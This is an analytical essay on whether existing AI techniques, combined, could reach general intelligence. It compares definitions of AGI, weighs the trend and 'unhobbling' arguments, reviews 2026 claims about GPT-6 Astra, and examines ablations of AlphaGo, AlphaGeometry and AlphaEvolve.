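# Could existing AI techniques, combined, reach general intelligence? How to judge the claim and the expert forecasts of when

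## What is being claimed, and what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Until about 2020, almost every AI system did a single job, such as recognising faces or playing Go, but a single large language model can now write, translate, program and do mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods, combined and scaled up, are enough for general intelligence or whether at least one scientific breakthrough is still missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said in an October 2025 lecture that society had made "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, R&D World reported.

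Much of the argument is unproductive because people use the same words for different claims and apply different standards for general intelligence. Anyone judging the claim has to specify both the claim and the standard before assessing the evidence.

### The existing techniques

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers show a neural network trillions of words, and often images, audio and video, cut into small units called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to lower the average of −log *p*. As it learns to predict well, the network picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

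Reinforcement learning usually starts from the pretrained model. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. People can score attempts by comparing answers, or a program can score them by checking a mathematical result or testing code. The method works best when attempts are easy to check.

Longer reasoning at the time of use applies more computing to each question without changing the model's weights. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and corrects itself before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum on ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A higher effort setting didn't always give a higher score, since the model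 scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none.

Search means generating many candidate moves or answers, evaluating them, and exploring the promising ones further, as chess programs do. With tool use, the model issues a command (run this code, open this web page), ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. With retrieval, software finds passages relevant to the question in a document collection and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use facts that aren't stored in its weights.

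A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that connects these and gives it memory and repeated attempts. It can matter as much as the model. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The same model at the same setting scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

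### Three different claims

The scaling claim is that one technique, usually pretraining, will reach general intelligence if developers scale it up enough. The weaker sufficiency claim is that some combination of existing techniques, each at whatever scale it needs, would be enough. The breakthrough claim is that no such combination would be enough, and that someone must first find a method that scaling, tuning or combining the existing ones could not produce.

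If scaling alone were enough, a combination would be enough too, so the scaling claim is the hardest of the three to defend. The sufficiency claim and the breakthrough claim contradict each other, and evidence against pure scaling doesn't show which of them is right, although people often present it as if it did. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. According to R&D World, he favors modular and hybrid systems instead. If the parts of such a hybrid already exist, his proposal is a version of the sufficiency claim, so his being right about scaling would not refute that claim.

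The leading laboratories also combine techniques rather than scaling only one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that better pretraining makes every other step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from its own attempts.

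The claim that existing techniques are enough also needs a limit on computing power. A method that would reach general intelligence only with a million times today's computing is sufficient in principle but useless for a forecast. Systems built from existing techniques might also discover the missing method themselves. Whether that counts as support for the sufficiency claim or the breakthrough claim is a matter of convention, but a judge who hasn't decided beforehand will be tempted to choose whichever answer they prefer.

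### Was the reasoning model a breakthrough?

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 scored about 74% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with about 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

This can be seen as a new combination of existing techniques, because reinforcement learning was decades old, language models were familiar, and researchers had shown by 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps. It can also be seen as a breakthrough, because larger pretraining runs had not produced a comparable jump, and the method added a second way to improve performance, by using more computing power when the model is answering. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, called o3, the successor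 that OpenAI announced that December, a "breakthrough."

By the strict definition above, o1 was a combination, but nearly every advance in AI looks like one once someone has taken it apart. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also joined components that researchers had already published. If any joining of old parts counts as "existing techniques", almost no result could refute the sufficiency claim, and if any surprising joining counts as a breakthrough, almost none could confirm it. A sceptic and an enthusiast could each have claimed o1 as a success for their side without changing a forecast.

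The workable way to define "existing techniques" is to list in advance those that are published and working on a given date, state how much ordinary engineering may go into combining them, and treat anything else as new. This leaves fewer borderline cases and stops people from classifying them after the result is known.

### Four definitions of the target

Two of the most quoted definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked each respondent about one of them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people who work at it, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For HLMI, the survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human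 is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The survey's combined forecasts put the two 69 years apart, although the definitions sound nearly equivalent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition used by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and successful forecasters. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, not when a measurement would show that it does. A footnote instead describes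 the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses no economic criterion and counts a system as generally intelligent if it has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult.

| Definition | Human standard | Tasks covered | Cost condition |
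|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | Better than human workers | Every occupation, physical ones included | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP panel | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times human cost |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None |

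Hendrycks and colleagues turned their sentence into a test by drawing on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by finding which test scores rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the test leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen broad abilities and builds its ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

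| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

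The ten separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new experience, and a single average hides that difference. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds another measure on the same ten scores. The result depends heavily on the formula. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 zero because one of those scores is zero.

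The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 coevolution paper still used the scores from the original table. The 57% figure is the score of a 2025 model, not a measure of current AI. The test consists of task descriptions that people assess by hand, with no automatic benchmark to rerun. Outsiders could score a newer model themselves, but they might not agree on the marks.

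### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took that remark as a sign that the term had become marketing. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to Fortune (2026). Neither executive gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

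Huang had given a modest one that spring, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Astra isn't a serious candidate for HLMI or FAOL, because both include physical work. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports that in November, after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no fully autonomous driving, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. His objection applies if general intelligence means HLMI, but not if the definition covers only work at a computer.

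The LEAP definition is of this kind, and Astra very probably falls short of it too. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows. These scores don't compare Astra with professionals, so they aren't conclusive, but they are hard to reconcile with beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job. They are easier to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because "most" is a much lower bar than 90% in every occupation.

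Nobody has published an official score for Astra on the ten-ability test. The consultancy Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends. If that means another zero for long-term storage, its total cannot exceed 90, whatever it scores on the other nine abilities.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. That seems right. Learning one family of puzzles efficiently is evidence that a system can learn any skill, but those puzzles are a small sample of the skills humans can acquire.

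Forrester does say yes, applying criteria it published in August 2025. The first stage requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but a system that needs close supervision in one domain is far from what most people mean by "general". Forrester also accuses Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, of moving the goalposts by turning to ten harder tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. But Marcus (2026) makes clear in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the bet dates from the end of 2024, before the ten-ability paper appeared. He therefore didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, though he did choose the harder of two standards he had already endorsed.

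Some of the disagreement is about the measurements themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI changed several published figures after launch, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. But most of the disagreement arises because people hold Astra to different standards, so they reach opposite verdicts even when they accept the same scores. A newer model won't change that. In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, judged Claude Fable 5.2 against his own standard, parity with most human experts on most intellectual work at a computer. He concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it "almost" met that standard.

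### The order of work

The order matters, because each step uses the result of the one before it.

1. Write down the target: which tasks, what human standard, whether physical work counts, what cost is acceptable, and who decides.
2. State the claim, with a dated list of existing techniques and a limit on computing and time.
3. Examine systems that already combine techniques, and find out which component produced the gain by comparing results with and without it.
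4. Take the alleged missing pieces one at a time. For each, ask whether the target needs it at all, then whether an existing method supplies it and at what scale.
5. Convert what remains into dates: a probability that a breakthrough is needed, and a spread of times for finding it and putting it to use.
6. Bring in expert forecasts, after checking that the experts answered a question about the same target.
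7. Score those experts on earlier questions that events have since settled, and weight their forecasts of AGI accordingly.

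## The case that existing techniques suffice once combined

The case for the sufficiency claim rests mainly on two arguments. The trend argument is that current methods keep producing gains and will reach general intelligence if nothing stops them. The removable-limits argument is that today's models already have most of the necessary ability, and that better tools, memory and training will bring it out. People often conflate the two arguments, although they rest on different premises.

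### The trend argument

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of a charity that gives careers advice, published a version of the trend argument in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. By AGI he means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He states some of these premises outright, and the argument needs the others:

1. Larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and scaffolds have each raised performance.
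2. All four can keep growing until at least 2028.
3. Their gains add up.
4. The tasks on which researchers measure those gains are a fair guide to the rest of human work.
5. The combined trend reaches AGI before chips, money and researchers run short, which Todd expects around 2030.

There is strong evidence that each driver has worked. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing used in training each year, and better algorithms make it go about three times further. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and most of the improvement from there to GPT-4 came from using that computing for pretraining. Developers then used reinforcement learning to produce o1, which scored 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. When OpenAI let o1 think 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept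 rising.

Scaffolds benefit from all of this because small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose booking a hotel takes 20 steps and any failed step ruins the booking. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%. This calculation is rough, since a real agent can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows how a modest improvement in the model can make an agent useful for tasks it previously failed too often to handle.

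It is less certain than it was in 2025 that the drivers can keep growing. Todd reports that pretraining has grown more slowly, which he attributes to developers finding better uses for their compute. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so developers can no longer expand it much faster than their total compute. That total is still tripling each year. If the makers of chip-printing machines can raise chip output by only 20% a year from 2029, and each chip improves by 30% a year, growth in total compute would fall to about 50% a year. Todd thinks two years' progress at the current pace would then take three to five years.

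Todd (2026) reviewed his 2025 article in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and concluded that all four drivers had kept working and that progress had mostly been faster than he forecast for 2026. He was assessing his own forecast, 18 months into a period that runs to 2028 and beyond. Still, the review counts in favour of the first two premises. But fast progress on the measured tasks doesn't show that progress on the remaining tasks will follow.

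It is harder to establish that the gains add up. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing them. If a model trained with computing C is given a tool or a scaffold, and a plain model would have needed computing C′ to match the result, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. On questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train.

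If such gains were independent, they would multiply, so three techniques with gains of 5 each would give a combined gain of 125. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combinations give much less than this on any one task, though they lacked the data to say how much less. In one case, extra training on cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on school maths problems, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised it only to 6. On competition maths, the same vote appeared to multiply the gain by about 700, but the researchers warned that some of these estimates looked implausibly high. The trend argument can still hold if combining techniques brings diminishing returns, provided the gains don't cancel out, but it can't assume that they multiply.

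The premise about representative tasks seems the weakest, because much professional work lacks the easy checks that suit reinforcement learning. According to 80,000 Hours, in September 2026 the best models could do software and research tasks that take a skilled person over 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about three hours long. Most jobs also contain projects that last months and have no agreed measure of success. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so output less than doubles.

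Todd replies that METR, which runs those measurements, finds similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. This supports his case, but even those tasks were clear enough for somebody to write down and score.

Another difficulty is that the trend argument supports an early date better than it supports the claim that existing techniques suffice. Todd expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, because one has appeared every year or two, and he names learning from small amounts of data and continual updating of the weights as likely targets. Forecasters can count on such discoveries, but defenders of the sufficiency claim can't if the new driver is a new method. The recent trend already includes one innovation, the reasoning model of 2024, and anyone who extends the trend is assuming there will be more.

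The article's definition of AGI also changes. In one extrapolation, AI revenue grows from about $100 billion a year to $10 trillion around 2030, which would imply a system close to AGI. AGI there means doing most remote work tasks, a lower bar than beating people at almost all cognitive tasks. Assuming no major pause, Todd gives very roughly a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else.

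### The removable-limits argument

Someone who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, however able they were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this comparison in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published in 2024. Language models were in that position until people let them write out their steps, and he called the removal of such handicaps "unhobbling". His argument needs three premises:

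1. The trained model already has most of the ability required.
2. A short list of limits keeps it from using that ability.
3. Known methods, or small changes to them, can remove every limit on the list.

He cited METR's tests of independent work, on which the same GPT-4 base model scored 5% with no additions, 20% with the training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolding.

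Aschenbrenner also listed the limits that remained in 2024, which makes his argument easier to test than most. Models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, couldn't work alone for days, and had no information about the user's company. Two years later, they think before answering, operate computers and work alone for hours. He had guessed that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct itself, and OpenAI released o1 within months. He was right about the method, but reinforcement learning now takes up much more of training than he guessed.

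Long-term memory remains unsolved. Longer inputs partly substitute for it. Aschenbrenner cites a Google model that learned a rare language from a dictionary and a grammar placed in its input. But a model loses what it learns this way once the input is gone, and Forrester made the same complaint about Astra. If the target requires long-term memory, this gap alone is enough to make the third premise false.

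Better scaffolds do bring out ability that a model doesn't show with a single scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and differed only in prompts, workflow and tools. Of 300 software faults, the best agent fixed 147, and the five together fixed 184. Part of that difference may come from having five attempts instead of one.

A scaffold can also supply an ability that the model appears to have. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) separates an open task, where the agent has to discover the method, from a heavily scaffolded one, where it only has to carry out and adapt a method it is given. Success on the scaffolded task shows that the model can follow a good procedure, but for the removable-limits argument it also matters whether the model came up with that procedure itself.

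### Does reinforcement learning bring out ability or create it?

If a model already has the ability, training should only have to bring it out. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The training had raised accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME competition from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

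This looks like hidden ability, but the substituted choices came from the trained model. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening word but used the original model's own first choice where the two models' choices differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The original model could do most of the reasoning, but it didn't reliably make the right choice at the few points that decided the answer.

Another common test gives the untrained model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that an even smaller model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. But saying that a model already has an ability means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, yet few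 people would say that it can do the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one roughly a quarter of the time.

There is also evidence for the opposite view. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes single steps more reliable until the model can join them into chains it could not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A chain of ten independent steps succeeds about once in a thousand attempts if each step succeeds 50% of the time, but about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but were clearly linked to it by the end.

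How much training can improve a model seems to depend on what the model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that, for a common family of reinforcement learning methods, a model that never produces a correct answer cannot improve, because it receives no reward. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes the creation of new abilities to larger systems that combine reinforcement learning with search, interaction or new information. If that is correct, it favours combining techniques over relying on rewards alone.

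The two arguments for sufficiency depend on different answers to whether reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities or builds new ones, and an advocate can't claim both answers for the same skill. If it only brings out what pretraining put in, the removable-limits argument is right about hidden ability, but reinforcement learning can't add an ability that pretraining never supplied. If it builds new abilities, the models had less hidden ability than Aschenbrenner supposed, and the trend has more room to continue.

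### Minds built from parts

The plan to assemble a mind from components is much older than language models. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that researchers should stop modelling memory, learning and problem solving separately and build one architecture for all of them. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom since the early 1980s. Soar stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal, searches for an answer, and keeps the result as a new rule. One version flew simulated military aircraft in a large American exercise in 1997, using thousands of rules that covered only flying and that programmers had written from pilots' expertise.

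In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky proposed that intelligence arises from many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. He presented this as a theory and did not build a complete working system.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, argued that components such as logical inference and evolutionary search can work on a shared store of knowledge and help each other when they get stuck. He calls this cognitive synergy. It should make the combination worth more than the sum of its parts, the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues suspected about combining techniques on one task. From 2008 Goertzel and his collaborators built OpenCog on this plan. It controlled animals in virtual worlds and helped run the conversation of a humanoid robot, Sophia, and they have since been rebuilding it as OpenCog Hyperon. Neither Soar nor OpenCog came close to meeting any of the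 usual definitions of general intelligence. Goertzel's theory allows for this, because synergy might appear only once most of the parts are in place, but that also makes the theory hard to refute.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why such projects stall. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern over 70 years of AI research: building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress levels off and a simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes it. In 1997 deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that researchers keep making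 this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed, even though its cost keeps falling. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

This is a serious objection to Soar and OpenCog, because people designed their parts and wrote most of the knowledge that Soar's pilots used. It is weaker against current systems. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both learning methods, and a reasoning model learns for itself how to try alternatives and backtrack. Sutton himself recommends combining learning with search.

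People still write scaffolds by hand, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *SimpleEvol* (2026) applies the lesson directly, arguing that elaborate hand-designed procedures don't reliably help and that simple ones let a better model produce better results. But *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) finds that supplied procedures still matter with GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. One small change to the agent raised its average scores on two kinds of puzzle environment but had small, mixed effects on command-line work. A possible reason, given in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), is that the lesson holds most strongly where data is abundant, which leaves room for human-designed structure in novel, high-level tasks.

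Models have also begun to write scaffolds for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored higher with them than without in all 72 runs. The best scaffold raised its score from 0.49 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 from a human-inspired scaffold. This removes the human designer but only part of Sutton's worry, because the best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting the structure of the particular test. The possible gain was also smaller when the model being helped was stronger.

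Sutton has since publicly sided with Marcus on the limitations of language models, R&D World reported. This fits the essay fairly well, though Marcus presents it as a reversal. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Today's combinations are largely learned, which answers the objection to hand-built parts but not the objection to systems that contain human discoveries.

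### Who holds the claim now

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, came closest to saying outright that existing techniques suffice when he said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, he was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now", a remark about pace that doesn't specify the method. His colleague Brockman told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. By AGI he meant a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task at a computer. R&D World reports that he is betting on one model architecture for text, speech and images instead of separate modules.

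In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI's exponential progress continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. This is the trend argument, and it leaves open which techniques would sustain that progress.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives a similar date but doesn't claim that existing techniques suffice. He said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years away. In undated remarks collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, he also said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed", and described his company's effort as half scaling and half innovation. If those innovations are new methods, he thinks AGI requires breakthroughs and expects them soon. A company leader can therefore predict AGI within a few years without believing that existing techniques are enough.

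All four men help to run businesses that gain when investors believe AGI is close. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. 80,000 Hours doesn't sell AI, but it wants readers to change careers because of it. These interests are a good reason to give little weight to the speakers' confidence, including confidence based on unreleased models that outsiders can't inspect. But they don't affect results that outsiders can check. ARC Prize runs its own tests, and Zhang and colleagues have published their code, though some of them work for a Chinese company that trains its own models.

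## Testing the claim on systems that already combine techniques

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined techniques give less than their separate gains would suggest, and Goertzel expected them to give more. Researchers can measure this on systems that already combine techniques, usually with an ablation. They remove or replace one part, keep the rest the same, and see how much the score changes.

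With two parts, A and B, a full test needs four versions of the system. If S is the score, the extra value of combining the parts is

S(both) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither).

A positive result means the parts help each other. Zero means their gains add up, and a negative result suggests that their gains overlap.

Comparing a system with and without one of its parts is fair only if both versions use the same model and the same computing budget. Otherwise, the gain may come from a better model or more computing. If removing the part saves computing, the version without it should get extra attempts to make up the difference. Even a fair comparison is weak evidence of generality if it covers only tasks the system was built for. Testing generality requires freezing the system and trying it on a kind of task its designers didn't have in mind. Published ablations often leave this step out.

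### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It combined neural networks with tree search. A policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and then from games against itself, to give each possible move a probability. A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. To choose a move, the program repeated three steps thousands of times:

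1. Follow a line of play from the current position. At each turn, take the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy network favours, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move.
2. On reaching a new position, average the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end.
3. Use that number to update the average result of every move on the line.

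It then played the move it had explored most often.

DeepMind published an ablation for the successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full program rated 5,185 and its network without search rated 3,055, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win. The ablation probably understates what search contributed, because the network had learned by imitating the choices that search made during training. Earlier Go programs that used search without deep networks had reached only strong amateur level.

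A later version, AlphaZero, used the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind supplied the rules and trained a new network for each game, so each trained system played only one. The sufficiency claim is about a single system, so a method that works in many fields only partly supports it.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's approach to a formal language called Lean. The system proposes proof steps, Lean accepts or rejects them, and the system learns from the proofs that succeed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and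 a separate system, AlphaGeometry2, solved a fourth. The four solutions were enough for a silver-medal score, but people had first translated the problems into formal language, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The original AlphaGeometry has one of the most informative ablations of any combined system. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which joins a language model to a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. The engine first deduces everything it can from the problem. If it hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The language model's additions matter because there are infinitely many points one could add, and the engine has no way to choose among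 them.

The model learned which points to add by training on synthetic problems. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce what followed from each, and extracted 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of those proofs needed an added point. The researchers then tested versions of the system on 30 IMO problems.

| Version | Problems solved (of 30) |
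|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full symbolic engine (geometric rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 choosing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules choosing points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The formula above gives an extra value of only 1 for combining GPT-4 with the engine (15 − 14 − 0 + 0). The symbolic engine, which involves no learning, scored 14 on its own, and adding the specially trained model raised the score by 11, to 25. So combining the parts did help, but only after one had been trained to do exactly what the other couldn't. To match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, Trinh and colleagues gave the version with hand-written rules 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half.

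How much a part seems to contribute also depends on what replaces it. The hand-written rules in this comparison were rigid, such as "if these two midpoints exist, add that one". *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaces the neural network with a better rule, which tries simple constructions and keeps a point if it turns out to lie on a line or circle for a non-trivial reason. If the gold-medal claim in its title holds up, AlphaGeometry needed a good way of choosing points, but it didn't have to be a language model.

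The evidence for generality is weak. The 30 problems were the ones that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express, about 75% of the IMO geometry problems considered. They excluded inequalities and combinatorial geometry. On a broader set of 231 geometry problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%. The trained model added much less on this set, partly because the engine with hand-written rules had left few problems unsolved.

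*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next version of the system solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. It had a stronger language model, a faster engine and a better search, but its developers also extended the formal language to cover 88% of the problems instead of 66%. The old system solved about 82% of the problems it could express (54/66). At that rate, the wider formal language alone would have raised the total to about 72%, accounting for 18 of the 30 percentage points gained. This estimate is rough because the newly covered problems may have been harder, but much of the added range probably came from people redesigning the formal language.

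### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, applies to more kinds of problem because it works on computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. Pick an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
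2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and ask a language model for a change to the code.
3. Apply the change and run the evaluator on the result.
4. Store the new program and its score in the database, and start again.

The language model's bad suggestions do little harm because the evaluator gives them low scores. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, from 1969.

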